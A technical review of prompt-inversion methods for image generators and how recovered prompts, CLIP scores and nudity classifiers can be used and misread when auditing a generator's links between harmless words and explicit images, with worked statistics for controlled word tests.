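The predicted word probabilities are less useful for debugging than they could be because they also reflect the habits of the people who wrote the prompts. If users who want a fantasy portrait usually add "highly detailed", the network learns to predict those words from portraits, even if they don't affect the generated image. Likewise, if users often put a harmless word next to an explicit request for nudity, the network will predict that word from nude pictures, whether or not it affects the generator.

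### PRISM

Unlike these methods, PRISM, which He and colleagues proposed in 2024, repeatedly checks prompts by generating pictures from them. As Williams and colleagues describe it, a vision-language model proposes a prompt for the target image, a generator makes a picture from that prompt, and a vision-language model acting as judge scores the result. The prompt, picture and score then go into the input for the next proposal. The models' weights never change, so any improvement comes from this growing record of earlier attempts.

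Williams and colleagues ran six such loops in parallel for five rounds each, with GPT-4o-mini as the vision-language model and SDXL-Turbo, a fast version of SDXL, as the generator. This gives 30 prompts per image, far fewer than the 512 candidates that GCG scores at every step. Thirty are enough because even the first proposals describe the picture sensibly. PRISM also needs only the generator's pictures, which makes it suitable for commercial systems.

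### Visually Guided Decoding

Kim and colleagues wanted readable prompts without the cost of generating pictures during the search. They begin with an explanation of why earlier searches return gibberish. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of an image $I$ given a text $T$ is

$$P(I \mid T) = \frac{P(I)\,P(T \mid I)}{P(T)}$$

The image is fixed, so $P(I)$ does not matter, and the best prompt is the text with the highest $P(T \mid I)/P(T)$. This ratio is high for text that is likely for this image but unlikely in general, so a search for the best match favours rare combinations of words.

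Their remedy is to reward probable text. Visually Guided Decoding looks for the text with the highest value of

$$\log P_{\text{LLM}}(T) + \lambda \log P_{\text{CLIP}}(I \mid T)$$

Here $P_{\text{LLM}}(T)$ is the probability a language model assigns to the text, and $P_{\text{CLIP}}(I \mid T)$ is a probability based on CLIP similarity, which stands in for the generator. Kim and colleagues instead put a weight of 0.67 on the language term, which ranks texts the same way as $\lambda = 1/0.67$, or about 1.5. With this weight, a token that is ten times less probable than another as the next word scores higher only if its CLIP probability is at least 4.7 times as high.

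The method builds the prompt from left to right:

1. Compare the image with every token in CLIP's vocabulary and start from the best match.
2. Get the ten most probable next tokens from the language model.
3. Score each extended prompt with the formula above and keep the ten best.
4. Extend each of these with its own ten most probable next tokens, score the resulting 100 candidates and again keep ten.
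5. Repeat the previous step until the score stops improving or the prompt reaches its maximum length.

This procedure is a beam search. In the standard version, the language model is LLaMA2, which receives only an instruction to write a prompt for Stable Diffusion and the tokens chosen so far, so all information about the picture comes from CLIP. But after the first token, CLIP can only select from the language model's suggestions. Even if CLIP linked a harmless word strongly to nude pictures, the search would miss it unless the word was a likely continuation of the sentence. The language term therefore makes the search less likely to find the rare, revealing words that a developer most wants.

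Kim and colleagues removed each part in turn to see what it contributes, testing on the Lexica pictures. In this test, BERTScore compares the recovered prompt with the original.

| Version | CLIP similarity | BERTScore (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Language model and CLIP | 0.735 | 0.801 |
| CLIP only | 0.768 | 0.751 |
| Language model only | 0.487 | 0.791 |

CLIP alone gave the closest pictures, so making prompts more readable meant losing some similarity. More surprisingly, the language model alone (last row) wrote its text without using the picture, yet its BERTScore was almost as high as the full method's. A high BERTScore may therefore show little more than that a text sounds like a prompt.

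The similarity also depended on the CLIP model. It was 0.735 with the model whose text encoder Stable Diffusion 2.1 uses, but only 0.655 and 0.626 with two of OpenAI's CLIP models. When CLIP is used in place of a generator, it is therefore better to use the version that matches that generator.

The standard version is much faster than PEZ (15 seconds per image instead of 193) but not clearly better at matching pictures. Its best scores were 0.678 on COCO and 0.754 on Lexica, against 0.687 and 0.745 for PEZ. Replacing LLaMA2 with LLaVA, which does receive the image, raised its scores to 0.724 and 0.785. Kim and colleagues claim that this version had the best scores on all four of their image collections, but on Celeb-A, a set of celebrity portraits, they report 0.546 for it and 0.622 for PEZ. PH2P scored below PEZ on all four collections, the reverse of what Mahajan and colleagues had found.

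Kim and colleagues ran their experiments on Stable Diffusion 2.1, then entered the same prompts into Midjourney and DALL-E 2. In the published examples, the safety filters of both systems rejected some of the prompts from the methods being compared.

### From a caption to a vector and back

*EDITOR* returns to using the generator's gradients in the search but avoids projection to the nearest token. It starts with a caption, which the generator's text encoder turns into vectors. It then adjusts these encoded vectors, whereas PEZ and PH2P adjust the token vectors that go into the encoder. To guide the adjustments, *EDITOR* compares the generated picture with the target pixel by pixel, keeping the starting noise fixed.

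The adjusted vectors no longer correspond to any text, so a separate model translates them into words. This model is trained on texts paired with their encodings from the generator's text encoder. It writes a first guess, and a correction model then compares the guess's encoding with the adjusted vectors and revises the text, several times if necessary. The final text's encoding had a cosine similarity of 0.737 to the adjusted vectors, much higher than the 0.167 that *EDITOR* measured for projection, but the translation still loses some of what the search found.

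On COCO, with Stable Diffusion 1.5, *EDITOR* reports a CLIP similarity of 0.796 for its own prompts, 0.789 for PH2P, 0.759 for PRISM and 0.725 for Visually Guided Decoding. With 100 images, the lead over PH2P is too small to mean much. On the generated images of DiffusionDB, PRISM scored higher than *EDITOR*, 0.822 to 0.807. *EDITOR* had the best results on all four collections by LPIPS, a measure of visual difference that does not use CLIP. It also worked with SDXL-Turbo and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which combine several text encoders, but with somewhat lower similarity (0.792 and 0.785, against 0.829 for version 1.5 in the same test).

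Much of this success depends on the caption. When the search started from a random prompt, the similarity on a set of photographs dropped from 0.784 to 0.658, well below PEZ's 0.714. The gradient search can improve a good description but seems unable to find one on its own. It therefore probably stays near the caption and may miss an unrelated word that has the same effect on the generator. The fixed noise is another limitation, because the vectors may partly compensate for that particular noise.

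### Evolving prompts from pictures alone

Like PRISM, Buchnick and colleagues' PromptEvolver needs only the generator's output images. It uses a genetic algorithm, a search that keeps a population of candidates, combines the better ones and discards the rest. The vision-language model Qwen3-VL first writes ten different prompts for the target image. To make a new prompt, the algorithm selects two existing prompts as parents, favouring those with higher scores. Qwen3-VL keeps what the parents have in common and checks the target image to resolve their differences. In one case out of ten, it also makes a few further corrections as a mutation. The generator then makes three pictures from the new prompt, and their average similarity to the target is the prompt's score. After making ten new prompts, the algorithm keeps the ten best from the old and new sets combined. Five rounds take about six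 minutes per image.

The most informative comparison for PromptEvolver is a simple baseline in which Qwen3-VL writes 60 prompts at once and only the best is kept. PromptEvolver also tries 60 prompts, so the only difference is that it improves them in stages. With FLUX.2-klein-4B as the generator, the baseline reached a CLIP similarity of 0.79 on COCO, and PromptEvolver reached 0.83. The baseline matched or beat PEZ and Visually Guided Decoding on most measures. Buchnick and colleagues note that earlier methods were designed for other generators, so the prompts may not explain all of this gap.

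PromptEvolver's advantage over the baseline was smaller in human judgments than in CLIP scores. It had the higher CLIP score for 455 of 500 images, but 94 volunteers preferred it in only 54.5% of 956 comparisons. For portraits, they preferred the baseline.

Buchnick and colleagues also repeated the search with SDXL-Turbo and again beat the baseline. But when they used the prompts evolved for FLUX.2 in other generators, most of the advantage disappeared. On COCO, both methods scored 0.77 with SD3.5-Turbo, and the scores with SDXL-Turbo were 0.76 and 0.75. They treat this as evidence that the prompts transfer well. It could also mean that evolution found wording that suits FLUX.2 in particular, which would be useful for debugging because it would reveal something about that model. Or the search may have favoured prompts whose three pictures happened to turn out well.

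### Adding the noise, and writing in any order

Liu and colleagues' Dual Inversion recovers both an image's prompt and its starting noise. The prompt step combines several of the ideas above. Qwen3-VL describes the image's content but not its style, and CLIP selects keywords for medium, style, lighting and quality from a prepared list. The language model Llama 3 then merges the description and keywords into candidate prompts, and CLIP picks the best. Recovering both the prompt and the noise takes 19 seconds.

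Liu and colleagues tested the method on Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and PixArt-α. On DiffusionDB images with Stable Diffusion 1.5, the recovered prompt and noise together gave a CLIP similarity of 0.928, compared with 0.806 for Visually Guided Decoding. With the recovered prompt and random noise, the similarity fell to 0.807, so the gain came from the recovered noise, and the prompts were no better at reproducing a picture than those from Visually Guided Decoding. With the recovered noise and no prompt, the CLIP similarity was 0.739, but the picture was closer to the target in structure and by LPIPS than when they used both.

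Devulapally, Agarwal and colleagues use a diffusion language model in *Interpretable Prompts made Edit-Friendly* (CVPR 2026). Such a model fills in the tokens of a text over several passes, in any order, rather than from left to right. The method controls how similar the tokens are to one another, so that the prompt still works after someone swaps or adds a word. The researchers report that it recovers prompts about ten times faster than existing methods on three image datasets, and that the prompts carry over to several generators. The time saved depends on the baseline, since existing methods take from seconds to hours. The tolerance for edits could be more useful for debugging than the speed, because testing an association means changing one word and leaving the rest alone.

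The methods differ in whether the generator has any influence on the choice of words:

| Method | Source of the words | Generator's part in choosing them | Generators in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 captions | Captioner | None | Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, SDXL, PixArt-α |
| CLIP Interrogator | Captioner and keyword bank | None | Stable Diffusion 2.1, Midjourney, DALL-E 2 |
| PRISM | Vision-language model | Its pictures | SDXL-Turbo, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 |
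| Visually Guided Decoding | Language model | None, except through a matching CLIP | Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, SDXL, PixArt-α, Midjourney, DALL-E 2 |
| *EDITOR* | Captioner and translation model | Its gradients | Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL-Turbo, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium |
| PromptEvolver | Vision-language model | Its pictures | FLUX.2-klein-4B, SDXL-Turbo, SD3.5-Turbo |
| Dual Inversion | Vision-language model, keyword list and language model | None | Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL, PixArt-α |

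Scores from different papers are not comparable, because the papers use different generators, prompt lengths and CLIP models for scoring. Rankings also differ between papers. Visually Guided Decoding beat PH2P on COCO in the tests by Kim and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues, but lost to it in the tests in *EDITOR*.

### What a readable prompt can hide

As with AutoDAN's GPT-2 prior, a language model can add words that the image does not support. In an example from Kim and colleagues, the target image shows bears near a railway with a train. The recovered prompt leaves out the train but includes the phrase "their footsteps echoing through time". No picture can show this, so the phrase is easy to recognise as an addition. An added concrete noun would be harder to spot. If a language model's training text often mentioned some occupation in sexual contexts, the occupation could appear in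 a prompt recovered from an explicit image even though the generator has no such association. Repeating the search with a different language model would help to identify such words. Kim and colleagues got similar scores with LLaMA2, LLaMA3 and Mistral, so switching between them changes the scores little.

Captioners and vision-language models cause a different problem, because they name what is visible even if the generator would draw it without being prompted. PromptEvolver's instructions require the prompt to include all important visual elements. In one of its failures, the target was a man in a tuxedo with his bow tie undone, and the vision-language model's prompt mentioned the tuxedo but not the bow tie. The generator still drew a bow tie, but a tied one. Buchnick and colleagues presume that the tuxedo caused this, which would make it a harmless example of a learned association. If the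 prompt had mentioned the bow tie, nobody could have told from the picture that "tuxedo" was enough to produce one.

If the target image is explicit, a good captioner will also mention the nudity, so a developer will miss any harmless word that would have had the same effect. They would have to delete the explicit terms from the recovered prompt before testing the remaining words.

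## How accurate recovered prompts are and what they prove

Williams and colleagues call their 2024 benchmark the first head-to-head comparison of recent search methods for prompt inversion. The search methods did better on how well a prompt fits the target image, as measured by CLIP, but mostly worse on the prompt's wording and the images it generates. This matters for debugging because a developer who finds a suspicious word in a recovered prompt needs to know whether the word reflects an association in the generator.

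### The 2024 benchmark

Williams and colleagues drew 100 prompts at random from DiffusionDB and generated ten images from each with Stable Diffusion 2.1. They used seven methods to recover a prompt from each of the 1,000 images: PEZ, GCG, random search, AutoDAN with its language prior, AutoDAN without it, PRISM, and BLIP-2 captioning. They then generated two new images from each recovered prompt with Stable Diffusion. For each method, they could compare the ten images from an original prompt with 20 new ones.

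They compared the old and new images using two distances, FID and KID. Both rely on an image-recognition network that turns each image into a list of features. FID compares the mean $\mu$ and the covariance $\Sigma$ of the features in the two sets:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1 \Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

FID is too high when there are few images, even if both sets come from the same prompt. KID compares images in pairs and does not have this bias, so two sets from the same prompt should score about zero. To compare wording, Williams and colleagues used the cosine similarity between sentence-transformer vectors of the original and recovered prompts.

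| Source of the prompt | Text similarity (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) | KID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 1 | 209.8 | −0.001 |
| PRISM | 0.440 | 262.0 | 0.0385 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.397 | 270.1 | 0.0489 |
| PEZ | 0.346 | 280.4 | 0.0482 |

The top row shows the floor, which is the score of the original prompts. PRISM came closest to it on every measure. BLIP-2 beat PEZ on wording and FID, but PEZ was very slightly better on KID, so the two are nearly tied on images. AutoDAN with its language prior had a text similarity of 0.355 and produced images about as close as BLIP-2's. GCG, random search and AutoDAN without the prior did worse.

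PRISM led even though its loop tested prompts on SDXL-Turbo, a different generator from the one that made the images. BLIP-2 did well with captions that averaged only 10.6 tokens.

The text scores only weakly predict what a generator will draw from a prompt. *Investigating Prompt Engineering in Diffusion Models* (2022) compared changes in prompts with the resulting changes in images. It found that prompt similarity measured with a sentence transformer tracked the image changes less closely than similarity measured with CLIP's text encoder, probably because the generator encodes its prompts with CLIP.

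### Why CLIP is a poor proxy

All five searches maximise the CLIP similarity between the prompt and the target image. GCG and AutoDAN with the prior scored highest, with PEZ close behind. Even the weakest search, AutoDAN without the prior, scored above PRISM, BLIP-2 and the original prompts.

The comparison with the original prompts is the strongest evidence against CLIP similarity as a measure of how likely a prompt is to produce an image. The original prompts did produce the images, yet strings of odd tokens regularly score higher. Williams and colleagues conclude that CLIP similarity is a "poor proxy" for the relation between prompts and images.

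Recovered prompts can be inaccurate partly because the search tries so many candidates. CLIP's score for a prompt reflects the prompt's real effect on the generator plus some error. A search that tries a million candidates and keeps the highest-scoring one will favour those whose error is large and positive. Wen and colleagues saw a sign of this when longer prompts kept lowering PEZ's loss without improving the pictures.

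Other scores have the same weakness. Buchnick and colleagues ran PromptEvolver with several measures of image similarity as its objective, and on each measure the version that optimised it did best. On COCO, the version guided by CLIP scored 0.83 on CLIP, while the versions guided by other measures scored 0.79 or 0.80. On BLIP's measure, the version guided by BLIP scored 0.89 and the one guided by CLIP scored 0.86. Much, but not all, of the improvement carried over from one measure to another.

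CLIP also has limitations. *PROVE* notes that the main noun dominates CLIP's similarity score, and that adding correct detail can lower the score by diluting that noun's influence. CLIP also treats descriptions of counts or positions much like a bag of words. "A clothed man beside a nude statue" and "a nude man beside a clothed statue" might therefore score nearly the same, although only one describes a naked person.

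### A goblin and seven recovered prompts

Williams and colleagues illustrate the losses with a picture of a goblin. The original prompt asked for a friendly goblin with a big human nose, wide eyes, dark hair and big ears, covered in branches and moss, in the style of three illustrators. None of the seven recovered prompts mentions the nose, the eyes, the hair or the moss, and only GCG's has "ears". PRISM's prompt kept the friendly goblin and the branches. BLIP-2 described the goblin as a green troll with a smiley face.

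Some recovered words describe things that the original prompt didn't request. Five of the recovered prompts include a smile or a grin, which Stable Diffusion may have added because of the word "friendly" in the original. Three of the searches returned "frightening" or "scary", the opposite of what the user had typed. The recovered prompts don't show whether the face looked frightening or CLIP connects goblins with fright whatever the face looks like.

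GCG returned "criticalrole", the name of a web series about playing Dungeons & Dragons. Williams and colleagues suggest that this token evokes the game's creatures all at once. If so, a captioner would be unlikely to report the association. But the same prompt contains "goog", "substantially" and "believes". PEZ returned "revealed", and AutoDAN without its prior returned "wordpress". Williams and colleagues think unrelated tokens can stay in a prompt when a strong keyword has already made the score high. Someone who didn't know the series would have no reason to take "criticalrole" more seriously than "wordpress".

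### Whether later evaluations change the ranking

PRISM also outperformed PEZ in *EDITOR*, where PRISM's prompts produced images with higher CLIP similarity to the targets on all four image collections.

The ranking of BLIP-2 and PEZ is less consistent across studies. Liu and colleagues found BLIP-2 ahead on all three of their image collections and with all three generators, for example 0.758 to 0.720 on DiffusionDB with Stable Diffusion 1.5. In *EDITOR*, PEZ was ahead on Flickr photographs by both CLIP similarity and LPIPS. *PROVE* compared recovered prompts with the originals from Lexica on the newer generators FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5. With FLUX.1, a strong vision-language model asked to describe the picture had a higher text similarity (0.466) than STEPS, a newer search method (0.372), which in turn beat captions from BLIP, the predecessor of BLIP-2 (0.288).

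Liu and colleagues also contradict the finding that searches score highest on CLIP similarity. Of the methods they tested, PEZ had the lowest similarity between prompt and target image, 0.218 on DiffusionDB compared with 0.269 for BLIP-2. The way PEZ was run may partly explain this. Williams and colleagues kept the best prompt from each run and scored it on the same objective it had been optimised for, and a high score on one CLIP model does not necessarily carry over to another.

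Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o and Gemini 3.0 rate prompts and pictures separately. GPT-4o gave BLIP-2's prompts 7.5 for how well they matched the target image, but gave the pictures generated from them only 3.5. PH2P's prompts got 4.9 and its pictures 3.7. Gemini's ratings followed the same pattern. Evidently, a prompt that reads like a good description can work no better in the generator than one that reads like nonsense, so a developer can't judge a recovered word by how sensible it looks.

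### What a suspicious word may mean

A sexual word in a recovered prompt may simply describe what the picture shows. If the target is a nude, "nude" is a correct description and not evidence about the generator, even if the user never asked for nudity. The goblin prompt did not mention a colour, yet PRISM, BLIP-2 and AutoDAN with its prior all recovered "green". Stable Diffusion may make goblins green by default, or the moss may have caused the colour. Once "green" is in the recovered prompt, the user seems to have requested it, which makes the real cause harder to see.

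The association may also be present in CLIP but not in the generator. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022), the paper that introduced DALL-E 2, shows how the two can differ. When the word "iPod" appears over a picture of an apple, CLIP can classify the picture as an iPod and give "Granny Smith" a probability near zero. DALL-E 2's decoder, which draws pictures from CLIP's image vectors, still drew apples from that picture's vector. A CLIP search on the picture might well have returned "ipod". A website's name printed across an explicit picture could mislead a search in the same way.

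A sexual word in a recovered prompt may also be there by accident, because the search has to put some token in every position. In the goblin prompt, for example, "believes" probably has no more to do with goblins than any other verb. Repeating the search from other starting points will remove many of these accidental words, but not one that the search reaches easily from almost anywhere.

If a captioner or language model wrote the prompt, the word may come from that model. With CLIP Interrogator, it may come from the keyword bank. *PROVE* criticises captioning methods because nothing checks their claims against the image. It splits each description into short claims and keeps a claim only if CLIP scores it as fitting the relevant part of the picture nearly as well as the object's name alone. This would remove some invented words but keep every word that correctly describes nudity, so it does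 not help with the first problem.

A harmless word recovered from an explicit picture is more interesting than an explicit word, because it does not simply name what the picture shows. But the same doubts apply, since a word that fits a picture may still rarely make the model generate one like it. For example, "ears" fits a picture of a goblin, but a prompt that mentions ears will seldom produce a goblin.

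### The case for searching anyway

Williams and colleagues recommend captioning tools to people who only want a good prompt, but they think direct search is useful for understanding a generator. They compare it to counterfactual explanations of classifiers, which give a change to the input that would have changed the decision. For example, if a bank's program rejects a loan application, the explanation might be that it would have accepted the application if the applicant's income were £3,000 higher. Image generators don't make explicit decisions of this kind, but Williams and colleagues argue that they constantly make implicit ones about how to depict what is in the prompt.

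The comparison holds for what a search can find. A captioner describes only what is visible in the image, whereas a search can try any token in the vocabulary and might find one that no developer would have thought to test. But a recovered prompt is weaker evidence than a counterfactual. The bank's program processes the altered application with everything else unchanged, while a CLIP-guided search changes many tokens together and never runs the generator. A counterfactual test would change one word in an ordinary prompt and examine the images the generator produces.

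### A controlled forward test

This can be called a forward test, because it runs from the word to the picture. Suppose, purely for illustration, that several searches on explicit pictures have returned the word "lagoon". A developer could test it as follows:

1. Decide in advance what counts as explicit, which classifier will judge the images, at what threshold, and how many images to generate.
2. Write 20 neutral prompts with a gap for the word, such as "a watercolour of a ___ at noon".
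3. Generate ten images per prompt with "lagoon" in the gap, each from a different random start.
4. Generate the same number with a control word, using the same prompts and the same random starts.
5. Delete "lagoon" from the prompts that the searches returned and compare the images before and after.
6. Repeat everything with new random starts, and have another classifier judge all the images.

The control word has to match the suspect word in everything except the suspected link to explicit content. Adding any word changes the image somewhat, so comparing a prompt that contains "lagoon" with the same prompt without it would not isolate that link. "Meadow" is a better control because it is also a place, and "beach" is better still because, like "lagoon", it is likely to produce images of people in swimwear.

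Inserting the word tests whether it can raise the rate of explicit images on its own, while deleting it tests whether the recovered prompt's effect depends on it. If two words in a prompt each have the same effect, deleting either one may change nothing, so a developer who ran only the deletion test could miss both.

*Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) used a simple version of such a test on a larger scale. It ran one explicit-content classifier over the uncropped versions of all its generated images and compared the rates across attributes, gender and race. With a single classifier, any bias in the classifier can pass for a bias in the generator. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) combined two measures. One was a classifier that grades images as neutral, low, medium or high. The other came from a program that divides each person in the image into regions, and is the share of the visible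 person that is bare skin:

$$\mathrm{skin}(x) = \frac{A_{\text{body}}}{A_{\text{body}} + A_{\text{face}} + A_{\text{clothes}} + A_{\text{hair}}}$$

Each $A$ is an area in pixels, and $A_{\text{body}}$ counts only bare skin below the face, because including facial skin in the numerator would make a close-up portrait seem highly exposed.

### Eighteen images against two

Say the classifier flags 18 of the 200 "lagoon" images and 2 of the 200 "meadow" images. The rates are 9% and 1%, and the difference is 8 percentage points. A 95% interval for the difference is

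$$0.09 - 0.01 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.09 \times 0.91}{200} + \frac{0.01 \times 0.99}{200}} = 0.08 \pm 0.042$$

or about 4 to 12 points. The formula is rough when one of the counts is as low as 2, but a method better suited to small counts gives almost the same answer, 4 to 13.

The 18-to-2 split is unlikely to be due to chance. If the choice of word made no difference, each of the 20 flagged images would be equally likely to come from either group, as with 20 coin tosses. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 18 to 2 would then be about 1 in 2,500.

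Both calculations treat the images as independent, which is optimistic when ten of them share a prompt. If all 18 came from one or two prompts, the cause might be an unlucky combination of words rather than the word "lagoon" itself. A correlation of only 0.1 between images from the same prompt could widen the interval to about 2 to 14 points. Using more prompts with fewer images each would make the result more reliable for the same amount of computing.

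### When the classifier is wrong

The classifier's flags are not the same as explicit images. If $p$ is the true share of explicit images, $s$ the share of explicit images that the classifier catches, and $f$ the share of other images that it flags by mistake, then the rate it reports is

$$m = s\,p + f\,(1 - p)$$

*UnsafeBench* (2024), a comparison of programs that detect unsafe images, gives an idea of realistic error rates. One classifier missed 30.6% of unsafe images and wrongly flagged 16.6% of safe ones. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, missed 14.4% and wrongly flagged 42.5%.

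A classifier with the same error rates in both groups shrinks the measured difference between them. If the true rates were 9% and 1%, a classifier with the first pair of error rates would flag about 21.3% of the "lagoon" images and 17.1% of the "meadow" images. The real difference of 8 points would look like one of about 4, with an interval from about −3 to 12, and the developer might conclude that there was no difference.

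In the invented case, the classifier flagged only 1% of the control images, so it can't be making many false alarms on pictures of meadows, but it may still make them on pictures of lagoons. Suppose half the "lagoon" pictures contain people in swimwear, and the classifier wrongly flags 16.6% of those. That gives about 17 false alarms, plus one from the other half at the control rate, for a total of 18 even if none of the pictures is explicit. The skin measure wouldn't expose the mistake, because swimwear raises it too. Using "beach" as the control word would expose it, and so would looking at the 18 pictures.

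Good average accuracy does not guarantee that a classifier will correctly measure the share of images with an attribute. *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (2023) found that two classifiers with similar average accuracy can make different errors in this measurement, because the result depends on the accuracy within each class. Reported scores also vary with the set-up. *KidsNanny* (2026), a paper on a child-safety filter, tested Google's image classifier ShieldGemma-2 on sexual images from *UnsafeBench*. The classifier's F1 score, which reflects both missed images and false alarms, was 76.7%, whereas its developers had reported 64.2%. *KidsNanny* suggests the threshold, the instructions given to the classifier or the choice of test images as possible reasons. Because the threshold can affect the score, the advice is to fix it before seeing any results.

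Many classifiers also do worse on generated images than on real ones. In *UnsafeBench*, the F1 score of Stable Diffusion's safety filter dropped from 0.833 on real images to 0.727 on generated ones. The filter uses CLIP, so it is a poor independent check on words found through a CLIP search.

A second classifier helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) tested three classifiers on the same nudes from art history. Their false-alarm rates differed, and two of them flagged pictures of women significantly more often than pictures of men. Yet all three flagged 81 of the works. The study counts these flags as mistakes because it treats artistic nudity as safe, but a developer looking for any nudity would count them as correct.

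A person should therefore check the flagged images, and a sample of the others, without knowing which word produced them. *Selective Amnesia* (2023) did this with NudeNet, a detector that labels exposed body parts, and found six images flagged for exposed genitals that showed none, as well as frequent errors about gender. The calculation above needs the number of flagged images, which may be lower than the number of detections because NudeNet can label several body parts in one image.

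### Testing a thousand words

Fifty explicit target images with 20 recovered tokens each would give a developer 1,000 words to test. Generating 200 images per word at two seconds each would take four to five days on one machine, but the statistics are a bigger problem than the computing time.

A test at the usual 5% level can flag up to about 50 of 1,000 words that have no effect, half of them because they seem to increase explicit images. If ten of the 1,000 words instead had a real association and the test detected eight, the developer would have a list of about 33 suspicious words, 25 of them flagged by chance.

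The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so with 1,000 tests, the result for a single word must have a probability of 1 in 20,000 or less. The split of 18 to 2, at 1 in 2,500, would no longer qualify. The evidence about "lagoon" is unchanged, but a result like this is much more likely to occur by chance somewhere in 1,000 tests than in a single test.

One solution is a much larger control group, which many of the words can share. Much of the uncertainty in the invented example comes from having only 200 control images. If several thousand control images had established that the control rate is 1%, 10 flagged images out of 200 would pass the stricter threshold, and 18 would pass it easily.

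The developer could also use the first round only to choose candidates, then test the 20 most suspicious words again on fresh images. The threshold for 20 tests is 1 in 400, so a split of 18 to 2 in the second round would pass. The estimate of the effect should come from the second round alone, because chance has usually inflated the first-round results of shortlisted words.

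## Explicit associations found inside CLIP

A developer can also look for suspicious words by starting from harmless text instead of an explicit picture. *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* (Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues, 2024) describes a search for images that CLIP scores as matching a given text. This method, called CLIP inversion, is the reverse of prompt inversion and does not use an image generator. Some harmless texts produced explicit images. Kazemi and colleagues attribute this to explicit material in CLIP's training data, which OpenAI has not published, and warn that generators with a CLIP text encoder may have the same associations.

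### Turning noise into a matching image

CLIP cannot draw, but it can score any image against a text. Pixel values can change by small amounts, so a gradient search can work on the image directly, without projecting anything to a vocabulary. For a text $p$, it looks for the image $x$ with the highest value of

$$\cos\big(g(A(x)),\, f(p)\big) - \alpha\,\mathrm{TV}(x) - \beta\,\lVert x \rVert_1$$

Here $g$ and $f$ are CLIP's image and text encoders, and $A$ is a random alteration of the image, called an augmentation. The other two terms are regularisers that discourage images that look like noise. $\mathrm{TV}$, or total variation, measures how much neighbouring pixels differ, and $\lVert x \rVert_1$ adds up the absolute pixel values. $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the weights of these two terms.

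The augmentation is needed because CLIP can give a high score to a pattern of pixels that means nothing to a person. Such a pattern usually stops working after a small rotation or a change of colour, whereas a picture of a bird still shows a bird. The search has four steps:

1. Start with random noise at a resolution of 64 by 64 pixels.
2. Make a batch of copies and alter each one differently, by rotating, shifting and rescaling it, changing its colours and, half the time, adding noise.
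3. Score the copies against the text and use the gradient to update the image they came from.
4. Repeat this 3,400 times, raising the resolution to 128 pixels after 900 steps and to 224 after 1,800.

The results are often recognisable, even for unusual combinations such as a panda mixing chemicals. They also reflect CLIP's poor handling of word order. For example, the text "A big dog chasing a small kitten" produced an image of a big kitten chasing a small dog. CLIP models trained on 12 or 15 million image-text pairs gave much worse images than the one trained on OpenAI's 400 million. A model could therefore produce few explicit images simply because inverting it works poorly.

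### A landscape and its nearest words

One of the texts was "A beautiful landscape". Kazemi and colleagues ran the search three times from different noise, and each time Stable Diffusion's safety checker, a classifier for explicit content, flagged the image. It also flagged images for a text about a map of Africa and another about a scientist doing research.

Kazemi and colleagues suspected that the landscape text lay close to explicit words in CLIP's embedding space. They compared its vector with those of 11,913 words, drawn from the 10,000 most common English words and several lists of profanities, insults and body parts. The 20 nearest words included "scenic", "mountains" and "peaceful", and none was explicit. But several of the words nearest to the resulting image were explicit.

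This second list is hard to interpret. The added lists account for about 16% of the words, so chance alone would put about three of their entries among the nearest 20. Far more than three appeared, but most were insults, some of them ethnic slurs, and only a few were sexual. About half contained the syllable "head". Words with a token in common tend to have similar vectors, so these matches are not independent. None of the 20 words describes a landscape, although the search had built the image to match one.

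The image could be close to explicit words even though the text was not, because an image can be close to both a harmless phrase and an unrelated explicit word. If an image has a cosine similarity of 0.4 to each of two texts, for example, the similarity between the texts can be anything from $2 \times 0.4^2 - 1 = -0.68$ to 1.

This limits what we can infer about a generator from the landscape result. The text encoder placed "A beautiful landscape" among harmless words, and the explicit words appeared only when the image encoder was involved. Stable Diffusion lacks the image encoder, so this association may never reach the generator.

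### Names of famous people

The results for famous people's names are more worrying, because some of the names were close to explicit words. Kazemi and colleagues made 100 images for each of nine names, five of women and four of men, and counted how many the safety checker flagged. They did this with three CLIP models of the same size and design (ViT-B/16). OpenAI trained one. The other two came from OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, and were trained on the public web collections LAION-2B and LAION-400M.

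| Training data | Women's names: average flagged per 100 (range) | Men's names: average flagged per 100 (range) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's | 66 (9–94) | 14 (7–22) |
| LAION-2B | 17 (6–43) | 11 (1–25) |
| LAION-400M | 37 (20–53) | 11 (3–19) |

With OpenAI's model, the checker flagged up to 94 images for a woman's name and at most 22 for a man's. The average for women's names was much lower with LAION-2B and fell between those two models with LAION-400M, while the average for men's names hardly changed.

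Individual names did not all follow this pattern. One man's count rose from 9 with OpenAI's model to 25 with LAION-2B and 19 with LAION-400M. By the same formula as in the "lagoon" example, the 95% interval is about 6 to 26 points for the first rise and about 0 to 20 for the second, so the second could be due to chance. One woman's count was 9 with OpenAI's model, 6 with LAION-2B and 50 with LAION-400M, so a name that looks harmless in one CLIP model may not be harmless in another.

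Kazemi and colleagues conclude that developers should choose CLIP's training data more carefully, and mention an earlier audit that found explicit images in LAION-400M. The data are a plausible cause because the models share a design, but each collection has only one model, and the models may also differ in how they were trained or how well inversion works on them. The paper gives no criterion for choosing the nine names, so the averages describe those names, not women and men in general. The counts range from 9 to 94, which suggests that the particular name matters a great deal. However, the paper doesn't include the names of unknown people or a plain text such as "a woman" for comparison, so the effect of the name can't be separated from the effect of gender.

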